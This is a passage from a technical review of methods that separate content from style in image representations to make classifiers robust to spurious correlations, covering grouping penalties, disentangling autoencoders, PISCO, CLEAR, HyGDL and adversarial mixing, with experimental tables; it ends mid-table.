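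Elephants are nearly grey already, so the two pictures in each pair looked much alike, and no pair showed a reddish-brown elephant. The penalty still removed the gap between the test sets, but the network had a 30% error on both, which is high for a choice between two animals.

### Men, women and glasses

The experiment on telling men from women uses unaltered photographs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen selected 16,982 training photographs in which most men wore glasses and most women did not. The first test set, with 4,224 photographs, followed the same pattern. In the second, with 1,120 photographs, every woman wore glasses and no man did. Each group consisted of photographs of the same person, and there were 500 grouped examples in total.

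The researchers also varied the share of men among the grouped examples. The table gives percentage errors.

| Men among grouped examples | Ordinary training, before reversal | Ordinary training, after reversal | With penalty, before reversal | With penalty, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 38.5 | 5.9 | 24.1 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 43.4 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 47.6 | 7.7 | 30.6 |
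| 95% | 1.9 | 49.0 | 9.4 | 29.6 |
| 99% | 1.7 | 50.1 | 10.5 | 32.9 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 49.4 | 10.1 | 35.7 |

The penalty helped in every row, but even with balanced groups the network made four times as many errors after the reversal as before it. As the share of men rose, the penalised network got worse on both test sets. The network learns from groups of men that the same man can appear with or without glasses, but it apparently applies this only partly to women. This problem does not arise in the linear theorem, which assumes that a style feature changes every image in the same way.

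Ordinary training ignores the groups, but it also performed worse after the reversal as the groups became less balanced. A likely reason is that some of the grouped photographs showed women with glasses. These photographs are exceptions to the spurious correlation and help any classifier that trains on them.

The researchers tested whether features from a much larger network would make glasses irrelevant. They fitted a logistic regression to fixed features from Inception V3, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The better features helped, but the classifier still relied on glasses. With balanced groups, the penalty reduced the error after the reversal from 30.3% to 21.7%, a relative reduction of 28%, compared with 38% for the five-layer network. It raised the error before the reversal only from 5.5% to 5.9%.

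Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tested whether the identity of the person matters. They put all photographs with the same class label into one group, so the penalty acted on the variance among all men and among all women. This did not lower the error after the reversal at any penalty strength. Penalising the overall variance of the predictions did not help either.

This may be because most of the men in the training data wore glasses and most of the women did not. A classifier that relied only on glasses would give most men one score and most women another. Its scores would vary little within each class, so the class-level penalty has little effect on this shortcut. The penalty may even discourage the network from using facial features, which vary more from one man to the next. Photographs of the same man with and without glasses expose the shortcut because his score changes with the glasses.

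### The price when no shift occurs

In all of these experiments, the penalty raised the error on images that followed the training pattern, so it is worthwhile only if the pattern breaks often enough. If the penalty adds $a$ percentage points of error on images that follow the pattern and removes $b$ points on images that reverse it, it lowers the total error when the share of images that reverse the pattern exceeds $a/(a+b)$. The last column gives this threshold for the reported results.

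| Experiment | Points added before reversal | Points removed after reversal | Break-even share of reversed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, grouped by person | 11 | 37 | 23% |
| Stick figures | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| Elephants and horses | 6 | 22 | 21% |
| Men and women, small network | 3.9 | 14.5 | 21% |
| Men and women, pretrained features | 0.3 | 8.6 | 4% |

In three of the five cases, the penalty would improve average performance only if at least about a fifth of all images came from the reversed condition. A user who cares most about the worst case might choose the penalty even if that share were much smaller.

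Part of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. While the spurious correlation holds, style provides extra evidence when the content is hard to see, and a classifier that ignores style can't use it. In photographs of 64 by 48 pixels, for example, thin glasses frames may be barely visible. Some of the loss also occurs because the penalty suppresses content by mistake, for example when two photographs of one person show the glasses from different angles. The small loss with pretrained features suggests that a network loses less accuracy if it recognises the content well. However, that classifier also had less accuracy to lose, since its error was already 5.5% without the penalty.

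This added error makes it hard to choose the penalty's strength $\lambda$. The usual method is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. If those data contain the same spurious correlation, this method tends to select a value at or near zero. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's rule, described earlier, is to take the largest $\lambda$ that does not raise the held-out loss considerably. A trainer who allows five extra points of error could accept the penalised network in the experiment on men and women but would have to weaken the penalty in the eyeglasses experiment, where it added 11 points.

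The value of $\lambda$ may not need to be exact. In the gender experiment, a wide range of values clearly improved performance after the reversal. The result depended more on $\lambda$ when weight decay was already very strong.

### Small samples and rotated digits

A spurious correlation can also arise by chance in a small dataset. For example, the people with glasses may happen to stand in front of darker backgrounds or be outdoors more often. To test this, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen returned to detecting eyeglasses but planted no shift. They took the 50 people with the most photographs in the CelebA training data and divided them into five datasets, each with ten people and 287 to 296 photographs. The test set had 2,578 photographs of other people.

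Models trained the ordinary way classified every training photograph correctly but had test errors between 18.1% and 26.0%. Grouping photographs of the same person lowered the errors to between 14.8% and 21.5%, a relative reduction of 9% to 29%. Here the penalty did not reduce test accuracy, because the chance correlations in the training photographs did not hold in the test set.

The researchers chose the strengths of the penalty and of weight decay using 2,766 additional labelled photographs, more than nine times as many as each training set contained. Anyone with that many labelled photographs would normally train on them. However, the penalty lowered the test error over a wide range of strengths, so the reliance on these extra photographs matters less than it otherwise would.

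They also propose using the penalty to look for unknown style features. In the first of the five datasets, the variance of the predictions among test photographs of the same person was 18.9 after ordinary training and 0.7 with the penalty. The difference suggests that the ordinary classifier relies on something that varies between photographs of the same person. A low variance does not prove that a classifier avoids relying on such features, since a network can also reduce the variance by shrinking all its scores. In the gender experiment with 99% men in the groups, the variance on test photographs rounded to zero, yet the error still rose from 10.5% to 32.9% after the reversal.

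When the style is known, the usual remedy is to add altered copies to the training data. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested whether grouping makes these copies more useful. They trained a network on 10,000 upright handwritten digits and only 200 copies rotated by 35 to 70 degrees. Ordinary training on all 10,200 images gave an error rate of 22% on rotated test digits, and grouping each copy with its original reduced it to 10%. One caption in the paper mislabels the 22% as accuracy.

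The penalised network also did better on rotated digits at every other number of copies tested, from 100 to 5,000. With only 1,000 original digits, it did better on upright digits too. These results agree with the theory for linear regression described earlier.

### Tests with larger networks in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has repeated the design with larger networks. Bai and colleagues' UrbanCars experiment, described earlier, used features from a pretrained network. *Invariance Pair Guidance*, a 2025 preprint since accepted by a journal, tests pairs on ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, and on a small network for coloured digits.

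The corrective update in its method, IPG, makes each internal feature's contribution to each class score more similar between the two images in a pair, and keeps images of different classes apart. If the network labels the two images differently in too many pairs, IPG limits the size of the ordinary update that follows so that it cannot undo the correction.

The hardest test for ordinary training is Waterbirds-100, in which every training picture of a waterbird has a water background and every training picture of a landbird has a land background. The researchers made 124 pairs by pasting the same bird onto the other background. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is more common among the women in the dataset. Here the researchers used an image-editing model to change the person's apparent gender while keeping the hair colour.

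The table gives percentage accuracy after the colours reverse for the digits, and on the worst combination of label and style for the other two datasets. The third column gives the accuracy when the researchers added the difference within pairs to the training loss without IPG's control of the updates, which is close to the conditional variance penalty.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Pair loss added | IPG | Number of pairs for IPG |
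|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 16.1 | 10.2 | 72.8 | 1,208 |
| Waterbirds-100 | 37.9 | 33.1 | 86.3 | 124 |
| CelebA hair colour | 47.8 | 72.2 | 74.7 | 1,208 |

Pairs worked well in larger networks, but simply adding the pair loss failed on two of the three datasets. A plain sum fixes $\lambda$ at a single value, so a stronger penalty might have worked. Still, the failure shows that a penalty can be too weak to overcome a strong shortcut, even with good pairs.

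A few pairs were again enough when the two images in each pair differed only in style. With 40 pairs, IPG reached 67.6% on the coloured digits and 83.9% on Waterbirds-100. Using 1,208 pairs removed almost all of the reliance on colour, judging by the 73.1% that the network trained on grey digits reached.

CelebA was harder because the image-editing model often changed the hairstyle along with the apparent gender and left visible traces of editing. Even with 1,208 pairs, worst-case accuracy varied by about eight points between runs, and average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. A method that trains a second network, giving more weight to images the first got wrong, reached 81.1% worst-case accuracy without any pairs. But this method needs exceptions in the training data, such as blond men. Waterbirds-100 has none, so pairs are more useful there.

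The researchers also chose IPG's settings using images that a trainer who does not know the later shift would not have. For the digits, they used held-out images with the colours already reversed. For the other two datasets, they used validation images whose style was known, and chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on the worst combination. On the digits, with one of IPG's settings at 0.1, lowering the permitted share of disagreeing pairs from 90% to 10% raised accuracy from 15.3% to 68.9%.

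### What a planted shift cannot establish

In the eyeglasses experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen drew a separate JPEG quality for each photograph, so quality varied within nearly every group. The penalty depends on this variation, which a real archive may lack if all photographs of one person come from the same camera.

Most of these experiments also plant only one style feature, so they cannot show whether a network that stops using it starts relying on another. This happened on UrbanCars, where training on pairs of images that differed only in background made the classifier rely more on a second object. In practice, a change of hospital or camera may alter several style features at once, as well as the mix of objects.

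A complete reversal of the correlation is also an extreme case. More often, a correlation weakens or disappears, and ordinary training then loses less accuracy. The large gains from grouping after a reversal show that the ordinary classifier relied on style, but they do not predict how much accuracy grouping would preserve in deployment.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen compared their penalty only with ordinary training and simple variants of the penalty. They argue that a direct comparison with methods based on environments is impossible because those methods need different information. Their experiments therefore give no reason to prefer groups to environments when a trainer could collect either. Error rates alone also cannot show whether a penalised network has lost the information about style or still carries it but has stopped using it.

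## Experiments that inspect what the separated representations contain

Researchers can inspect a representation directly to see whether it still contains information about style. They mostly use three tests, each of which can give misleading results.

### Swapping, probing and retrieval

A swap test needs a model with a decoder. The researcher encodes two images, combines the content code of one with the style code of the other, and decodes the result. If the separation worked, the decoded image shows the first image's object in the second image's style.

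A probe is a second, usually small, model that learns to predict a known factor from part of the representation while the encoder stays fixed. If a probe can predict style from the content part, style has leaked into that part. Likewise, content has leaked into the style part if a probe can predict the class from it.

In a retrieval test, the researcher picks one image and searches a collection for the images whose content codes or style codes are closest to its own. The closest images by content should show the same object in various styles, and the closest by style should show various objects in the same style.

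A representation can pass two of these tests and still be unsafe. Suppose the content part consists of two numbers. The first is a whole number from 1 to 20 that identifies one of 20 people. The second is 0.1 for a low-quality photograph and −0.1 for any other. Retrieval by content finds the right person every time, because a difference of 0.2 is small compared with the gap of at least 1 between people. The swap also looks right if the decoder takes the quality from the style code and ignores the second number. But a linear probe predicts the quality perfectly, and a glasses detector can also rely on it by giving the second number a large weight.

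A probe can also wrongly suggest that a representation contains style when content and style are correlated. In the earlier example of 200 photographs, 80 of the 100 with glasses were low in quality, compared with 20 of the 100 without. A probe can therefore predict quality with 80% accuracy from a representation that records only the glasses, while guessing would give 50%. Testing the probe separately on photographs with and without glasses avoids this mistake. A probe can also be too simple to detect style that is present, as when a linear probe fails because the style depends on whether two numbers in the representation have the same sign. Even when a probe succeeds, the classifier may not use the information it detects.

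People usually judge swaps by looking at a few pictures, and a poor decoder can blur the details that would reveal a leak. Retrieval results depend on which other images are in the collection, as in the camera experiment by Ramos and colleagues.

### The multi-level variational autoencoder

Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017), in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*, built the knowledge of groups into a variational autoencoder. Each group has one content code, and each image has its own style code. A training step works as follows:

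1. The encoder computes two normal distributions for each image, one for its style code and one for the content code of its group.
2. The model multiplies the content distributions of all images in the group, which gives a single distribution for the group.
3. For each image, the model samples a content code from the group's distribution and a style code from the image's own distribution.
4. The decoder reconstructs the image from these two codes.

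For a group $G$, training maximises

$$\sum_{i \in G} \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_i \mid c, s_i)\big] - \sum_{i \in G} \mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_i \mid x_i)\,\|\,p(s)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(c \mid x_G)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL terms measure how far the code distributions are from a fixed prior, so they penalize any information stored in a code. The penalty applies once per group for the content code but once per image for the style codes. In a group of ten, storing a person's identity in the style codes would therefore add about ten times the penalty of storing it in the content code. Anything that differs within the group has to go into the style codes, because the images share one content distribution. In a group with a single image, neither effect separates content from style.

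The product of normal distributions is again normal. For one content number, its variance $\sigma_G^2$ and mean $\mu_G$ are

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_G^2} = \sum_{i \in G} \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu_G = \sigma_G^2 \sum_{i \in G} \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Suppose a sharp photograph gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, and a blurred photograph of the same person gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The inverse variances are 4 and 1, so the pooled variance is $1/5 = 0.2$. The pooled mean is $(4 \times 1 + 1 \times 3)/5 = 1.4$, which is closer to the sharp photograph's mean than the plain average of 2 is.

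Each additional image lowers the pooled variance, whether or not it agrees with the others. A third photograph with a variance of 1 would reduce it to 0.17 even if it showed the wrong person. This can happen because Bouchacourt and colleagues used face photographs from search engines without removing errors.

The researchers trained one model on MNIST digits, grouped by class, and another on 401,406 photographs of 48,880 celebrities. The 25,000 people in the test set did not appear in training. When the researchers swapped codes between test photographs, the facial traits changed with the content code, while the background colour and the direction of the face changed with the style code.

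Larger groups helped in the examples shown. The model reconstructed one handwritten digit as a different digit when given a single image, but reconstructed it correctly after pooling evidence from four. For photographs of one person at different ages, pooling made the reconstructed facial traits more consistent. This second result is weaker evidence that pooling helps, because images that share a content distribution will get similar facial traits even if those traits are wrong.

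Bouchacourt and colleagues also trained probes to predict the class from each code. They trained each probe on content codes pooled over a fixed number of images, then tested it on codes pooled over that many or fewer. On the digits, the scores stopped changing beyond ten images. Differences below ten could partly come from pooling over fewer images in testing than in training. The content code was as informative about the class as the code of an ordinary variational autoencoder pooled in the same way, and the style code was not informative. Grouping therefore kept class information out of the style code but did not add any to the content code. Testing whether the content code predicts style matters more for robustness, because a classifier that uses the content code is safe only if that code contains no style. The evidence on whether it does consists of the swapped pictures.

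Two other designs failed. In one, the researchers averaged the content distributions of a group instead of multiplying them. On faces, the style code then seemed to store part of the identity, because swapping styles changed facial features. In the other, each image had its own content code, and a penalty discouraged differences within the group. With a large code, the model stored everything in the style code and made every content distribution equal to the prior, which reduced the penalty to zero. The entropy term in the theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues prevents this kind of failure, as does the loss on the labels in a classifier with a conditional variance penalty.

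### Post-processing pretrained features

Generative models for groups are hard to train on large collections such as ImageNet. Ngweta, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*, instead separate style from content in the features of a pretrained network. They choose $m$ styles, such as rotation and contrast, and for each style make one altered copy of each of the $n$ images.

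Their method, PISCO, first finds a direction for each style. It marks the original images as −1 and the altered copies as +1, then fits a linear regression that predicts this mark from the features. To find the content, PISCO looks for directions in which the features are large overall but change little between an image and its copies. It takes the $k$ leading eigenvectors of

$$\frac{U^\top U}{n(m+1)} - \lambda\, \frac{\Delta^\top \Delta}{nm}$$

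where the rows of $U$ are the features of all images and copies, and the rows of $\Delta$ are the differences between each copy and its original.

For example, suppose the features have a mean square of 4 along one direction and 5 along another, while the differences have mean squares of 0.1 and 3. With $\lambda = 0$, PISCO selects the second direction because it preserves more of the features. With $\lambda = 1$, the values are $4 - 0.1 = 3.9$ and $5 - 3 = 2$, so PISCO selects the first. GRIT, described earlier, also removes directions from fixed features, but it uses only the differences within pairs.

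Ngweta and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and $\lambda \to \infty$, PISCO recovers each style up to its scale and the content up to an invertible linear mixture. The theorem assumes that the features are a linear mixture of the true factors, that the alterations leave the content unchanged, and that no style is completely determined by the others. The researchers motivate the linear assumption with an earlier proof that contrastive learning can recover the true factors up to a rotation, though that proof has its own assumptions.

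The researchers tested PISCO on CIFAR-10 with two networks, one trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and the other trained with SimCLR on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. For each network, they fitted a single transformation for four styles, discarded the style directions and trained a linear classifier on unaltered images. The table gives percentage accuracy on altered test images.

| Test images | Supervised features | PISCO, $\lambda=1$ | PISCO, $\lambda=10$ | SimCLR features | PISCO, $\lambda=1$ | PISCO, $\lambda=10$ |
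|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 67.8 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| Contrast | 62.5 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| Saturation | 69.9 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Blur | 81.7 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 80.8 | 80.1 | 79.3 |
| Unaltered | 87.3 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 80.8 |

PISCO helped most where the original features were sensitive to a style. SimCLR features already handled three of the four styles well, and for those PISCO slightly lowered accuracy. In another test, a style was correlated with the class during training, and the correlation was reversed after training. The same PISCO transformations improved accuracy for both networks and all four styles, although Ngweta and colleagues had fitted them without using the correlation.

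The team measured how strongly the content features correlate with each style. With $\lambda = 1$, the typical correlation in the supervised network fell from 0.21 to 0.03 for rotation and from 0.24 to 0.06 for contrast. A linear probe can still combine many small correlations to predict the style. If 100 features are uncorrelated with one another and each has a correlation of 0.05 with the style, the probe explains $100 \times 0.05^2 = 25\%$ of the style's variance.

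Lower correlation did not always mean higher accuracy either. For rotation in the SimCLR network, the typical correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.06, but accuracy rose by only half a point. For blur in the supervised network, the correlation fell from 0.09 to 0.05 and accuracy did not change.

On ImageNet, the researchers created the styles with style transfer. They fitted PISCO on two styles, taken from a sketch of a dog and a Picasso-like painting of a dog, and also tested it on two similar styles, taken from a sketch of a woman and a Picasso self-portrait. With ResNet-50 features, PISCO raised accuracy from 47.8% to 51.8% on the woman-sketch style and from 47.4% to 51.4% on the self-portrait style, but lowered it from 75.7% to 74.9% on unaltered photographs. Some of the protection therefore carried over to related styles, though accuracy on them remained about 23 points lower than on unaltered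 photographs.

### One style space per augmentation

PISCO discards style, but a later task may need it. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, keep each style in a separate part of the representation, so that a user can later choose which parts to keep. They do this by controlling which alterations two views of an image share. With colour distortion and rotation, there are three kinds of pairs:

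| Difference between the views | What the views share | Part of the representation that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and rotation | Content | Content space |
| Rotation only | Content and colour | Colour space |
| Colour only | Content and rotation | Rotation space |

If the loss rewarded only agreement between views, the colour space could store a second copy of the content, since the views share that too. The loss therefore also rewards high joint entropy across all the spaces, which discourages storing the same information twice. A separate entropy term for the content space ensures that the content is stored there.

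Eastwood and colleagues extend the theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues to show that this training recovers the content as a block and each style individually. The proof assumes that the content and the altered styles are independent. This holds if an alteration replaces the old style completely, for example by giving every object a random new hue. If the alteration only shifts the hue, tomatoes remain redder than cucumbers on average, so the hue still depends on the content. Eastwood and colleagues call this arguably the most realistic case and consider recovering the individual styles infeasible in it.

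Their first experiments address the spare capacity problem described earlier, in which an encoder with too many outputs also stores style. They raised the weight on agreement between views during training, instead of keeping it fixed, until the disagreement was close to zero. On artificial data whose content was described by five numbers, the encoder then stored only content, even when it had more than five outputs.

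They repeated this on coloured dSprites images, with shape as the content and colour, size, orientation and two position coordinates as the styles. The table gives the $R^2$ of a linear probe at the strongest of three levels of alteration.

| Training | Shape | Average over styles | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, fixed weight | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| SimCLR, raised weight | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
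| VICReg, fixed weight | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| VICReg, raised weight | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

VICReg is a related method that spreads the outputs by controlling their variances and correlations. The probe could still predict the object's size fairly well, even though VICReg's average was only 0.13. If size were the spurious feature, a classifier could use it.

For ImageNet, Eastwood and colleagues used one style space for spatial changes (cropping and flipping) and another for appearance changes (such as colour and blur). They tested whether the representation kept more useful information for 13 other tasks. Contrastive methods usually train a small network, the projector, on top of the encoder and discard it afterwards, so the researchers tested the features both before and after it. ImageNet scores are percentage accuracy, spatial scores are $R^2$ times 100, and the last column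 averages the scores of all 13 tasks.

| Training | Features | ImageNet | Spatial tasks | All 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | After projector | 56.5 | 23.8 | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuned with style spaces | After projector | 57.8 | 24.4 | 48.8 |
| Trained from scratch with style spaces | After projector | 49.0 | 39.1 | 50.6 |
| SimCLR | Before projector | 68.1 | 51.9 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuned with style spaces | Before projector | 67.9 | 52.2 | 69.0 |
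| Trained from scratch with style spaces | Before projector | 61.7 | 47.1 | 62.6 |

After the projector, the style spaces preserved information that SimCLR loses, especially about position. But the features before the projector were much better for every kind of training, and there the method either gained at most a tenth of a point on average or lost six points. Encoders are normally used without the projector, so the method adds almost nothing in normal use. The experiment measured how useful the features are for other tasks, not whether a classifier resists a change in style.

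### Separation with class labels only

Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), in *CLEAR*, use neither pairs nor altered copies. They train a variational autoencoder with a content code and a style code, and use the class labels in two extra loss terms. For image $i$, let $A_i$ be the sum of $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/\tau)$ over the other images of the same class, where sim is the cosine similarity between codes, and let $B_i$ be the same sum over images of other classes. The two terms, averaged over the batch, are

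$$-\log \frac{A_i}{A_i + B_i} \ \text{ for content codes}, \qquad -\log \frac{B_i}{A_i + B_i} \ \text{ for style codes}$$

The first pulls the content codes of each class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The second does the opposite for style codes, penalising them when they cluster by class.

We can compare an image with one other image of its class and one image of a different class, using $\tau = 0.3$. If its style code is equally similar to both of theirs, the style term is $\log 2 = 0.69$. If the similarity is 1 within the class and 0 across classes, the term rises to 3.37.

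Sun and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the style code and the label is at most the style term plus $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of images in the batch. This guarantee is weak because the mutual information can never exceed $\log K$ when there are $K$ classes, so the bound adds no information when a batch contains more images than classes. The case for the penalty therefore depends on experiments.

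The team scored the separation from −1 to 1, based on how much more information about the label the average number in the content code carries than the average number in the style code. On MNIST digits with added stripes, zigzags and other changes, the score was 0.305 with both the content and style terms, 0.265 without the style term, and 0 with neither. Most of the separation by this measure therefore came from the content term, although the style code captured details such as zigzag lines only when the style term was present. Some settings raised the score but made the representation worse in other ways, for example by making it insensitive to whether the background had zigzag lines. Because the score measures only information about the label, it cannot show whether the content code also contains style.

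Sun and colleagues tested robustness to new combinations of class and style by training on a few randomly chosen styles for each class and testing on the rest. A small classifier received only the content code. Over ten random splits, the models with contrastive losses generally did better than the multi-level variational autoencoder, which used the classes as groups. Their advantage over an ordinary network varied between splits and levelled off as the number of training styles grew.

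They also used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. The multi-level model's scores varied much more between runs than CLEAR's, with standard deviations of 0.085 to 0.121 on the three accuracy measures, compared with 0.019 to 0.027 for CLEAR.

These results seem to conflict with those of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, who found that penalising the variance within a whole class did not help. But CLEAR also reconstructs the image, so the model has to store the differences within a class, and the style code is the natural place for them. The class-level variance penalty provides no such place and only penalises the classifier for using features that vary within a class.

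However, the data may matter more than the method. In the swap experiments with CLEAR, every combination of class and style occurred in training. In the tests with new combinations, a class usually appeared in several styles. Such images show that style can vary within a class. In the experiment on men and women, by contrast, glasses predicted the class well.

The style term may even be harmful when the spurious correlation is strong. In the example of 200 photographs with and without glasses, image quality carries 0.28 bits of information about the label, so the style term penalizes a style code that records it. The model can avoid this penalty by moving image quality to the content code, where the content term rewards features that separate the classes. Labels are enough when style is roughly independent of the class, but they cannot show that a feature closely tied to the class is spurious.

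### Style as the part orthogonal to content

*Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (Fu, Dong and Meng, 2025) describes HyGDL, a method that defines style geometrically, without labels. It gives an image and a copy with a different visual style to two versions of an encoder and trains their outputs to agree. The average of the two outputs gives the content direction. The part of each output along this direction is the content, and the rest is the style. For example, outputs of $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ have the average $(0.8, 0)$, so both have the content $(0.8, 0)$, and their styles are $(0, 0.6)$ and $(0, -0.6)$. A decoder then reconstructs both images from the features of a partly hidden image and the matching style vector. The main experiments use a content space with two dimensions instead of one.

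The two parts are perpendicular by construction, so measuring the angle between them cannot show that the separation worked. If the encoder gives the two pictures slightly different outputs for the same object, that difference also counts as style.

Fu and colleagues tested the HyGDL encoder on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using a kind of picture left out of training. Its average accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 50.1% for a version of SimCLR and 52.7% for a masked autoencoder (a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images) with style transfer added. On part of DomainNet, a larger dataset of the same kind, HyGDL reached 29.3%, compared with 22.6% for the masked autoencoder with style transfer. A method that started from a model pretrained on ImageNet reached 71.4% on PACS and 47.2% on the DomainNet subset, so pretraining may matter more than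 separating content from style.

### Whether separation itself improves accuracy

Sun and colleagues cite Locatello and colleagues as evidence that unsupervised disentanglement does not make later tasks easier to learn. The methods described here all use some supervision or chosen alterations, and several improved accuracy when the style changed. But they also changed other parts of the training, so the improvement may not come from the separation.

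HyGDL's ablations suggest that most of the benefit comes from making the encoder insensitive to style, which does not require a separate style code. Average accuracy on PACS fell from 58.1% to 51.8% without the loss that makes the outputs for the two styles agree, but only to 56.3% without the loss that requires the decoder to combine one image's content with another version's style. The second loss tests the separation most directly, since any style left in the content would interfere with the new style. Removing the reconstruction of the original image lowered accuracy most, to 37.7%, although Fu and colleagues describe the agreement loss as the most critical.

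PISCO allows a more controlled comparison because the pretrained network stays the same and only the post-processing changes. In the supervised network, removing style raised accuracy by about six points for three of the four styles and barely reduced it on unaltered images. In the SimCLR network, the same removal with $\lambda = 1$ changed accuracy by less than a point for every style. Increasing $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 raised accuracy by 7.2 points on rotated images but lowered it by about two points on unaltered ones. Whether separation helps therefore depends on how much the original classifier relied on the style, which a probe on the original features cannot measure by itself.

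## Training experiments with worst-case styles from image generators

A generator with separate codes for content and style can redraw a training photograph in a style that the classifier handles badly. The classifier then trains on the new picture with the original label. This is adversarial training, except that it searches for a difficult style instead of difficult changes to individual pixels.

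### Semantic adversarial risk

Classic adversarial training lets each pixel change by a small amount, for example 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. It never shows the network a photograph darkened by a third, because that changes a pixel value of 180 to 120. Raising the limit to 60 does not help, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. If an object has pixel values of 100 and its background has values of 200, the search for a worst-case image could set both to 150 and make the object disappear. A change in lighting is large but follows a pattern across the whole image, and make-up changes a whole patch of a face. A per-pixel limit either rules out such changes or also allows many others.

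Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, replace the pixel limit with a set $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations that preserve the label. The semantic adversarial risk is the expected loss when the worst of these transformations changes each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

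The transformations in $\mathcal{T}$ are defined using an ideal generator that produces each image from its content $c$ and style $s$. Each transformation keeps $c$ and replaces $s$ with any other allowed style. For this to preserve the label, the style must add no information about the label once the content is known, so $P(y \mid c, s) = P(y \mid c)$.

The maximum applies to each image separately. Suppose a classifier mislabels one photograph only in bright light and another only in dim light. Its error rate on these two photographs is 50% in either light, but its semantic adversarial risk, counted in errors, is 100%. Low risk is therefore a stricter requirement than a low error rate in the worst single environment.

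### Adversarial mixing

Gowal and colleagues' method, adversarial mixing, uses StyleGAN, a generator of the layered kind described earlier. The version for faces has 18 layers, each of which receives 512 numbers. Gowal and colleagues treat the coarse part of the code, the numbers for the first eight layers, as content, and the fine part, the numbers for the other ten, as style. Training works as follows:

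1. For each photograph, the encoder starts from the average latent code and adjusts it over 2,000 gradient steps until the generator approximately reproduces the photograph.
2. The method keeps the coarse part of this code and replaces the fine part with one from a random code.
3. Seven gradient steps change the fine part to raise the classifier's loss.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 from five random starts and keeps the picture with the highest loss.
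5. The classifier trains on this picture with the original label.

The comparison method, random mixing, trains on the picture from step 2 without any search.

The first step is harder than it seems, because several latent codes can produce the same picture. One of them might store part of the mouth's shape in the fine layers. The generator would still reproduce the photograph, but replacing the fine part would then change the smile. To prevent this, Gowal and colleagues add a mixing term to the encoder's loss:

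$$\underbrace{\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \sum_i \|A_i(\hat{x}) - A_i(x)\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{5} \sum_i \|A_i(x_{\text{mix}}) - A_i(x)\|^2}_{\text{mixing}}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the picture from the current code, $x_{\text{mix}}$ is the picture after the fine part of the code is replaced at random, and $A_i$ are the internal features of a pretrained classifier. The mixing term favours codes whose picture still resembles the photograph after the replacement. It has a low weight and does not compare pixel values directly, so the colours can change.

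The search also has to stay near plausible styles, since a generator may produce nonsense images from codes unlike those in its training. A vector of 512 independent standard normal numbers nearly always has a Euclidean length close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, so plausible styles come from codes of about this length, and random starts almost always qualify. The gradient steps can move each number in the fine part by at most 0.03 from its start, so the search covers a wide range of styles only if it has enough starts.

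### Results on digits and faces

In the first experiment, each class of handwritten digit had its own typical colour in training, while the test digits had random colours. Both mixing methods outperformed ordinary training and pixel-based adversarial training at every level of colour bias.

Gowal and colleagues then made some styles rare. They limited the digits to red, green and blue, used a linear classifier, and trained the generator mostly on red digits. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test digits.

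| Generator's training data | Random mixing | Adversarial mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| 99% red | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| 99.9% red | 53.6 | 85.0 |

If the generator reproduces the colours in the proportions of its training data, random mixing in the last row produces a green or blue digit in only about one image in 1,000. With five random starts, about one image in 200 has at least one green or blue start. Random mixing still reached 83.2% when one digit in 100 was not red, so the extra starts alone may explain much of the gain, with the gradient steps adding to it.

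Rare colours mattered much less for a convolutional network. When Gowal and colleagues trained the generator mostly on zeros, and so mostly on one colour distribution, random mixing reached 97.6% and adversarial mixing 98.8%. They think the gap was small because all the colours contain some red, green and blue, so the network could learn about rare colours from common ones.

The second experiment used unmodified CelebA photographs. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers for smiling and for three other attributes, which they left unnamed because of their sensitive connotations. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered test photographs, followed by the accuracy after a stronger search, with ten starts and 20 steps, for a style that causes an error.

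| Training method | Smiling | Attribute 1 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
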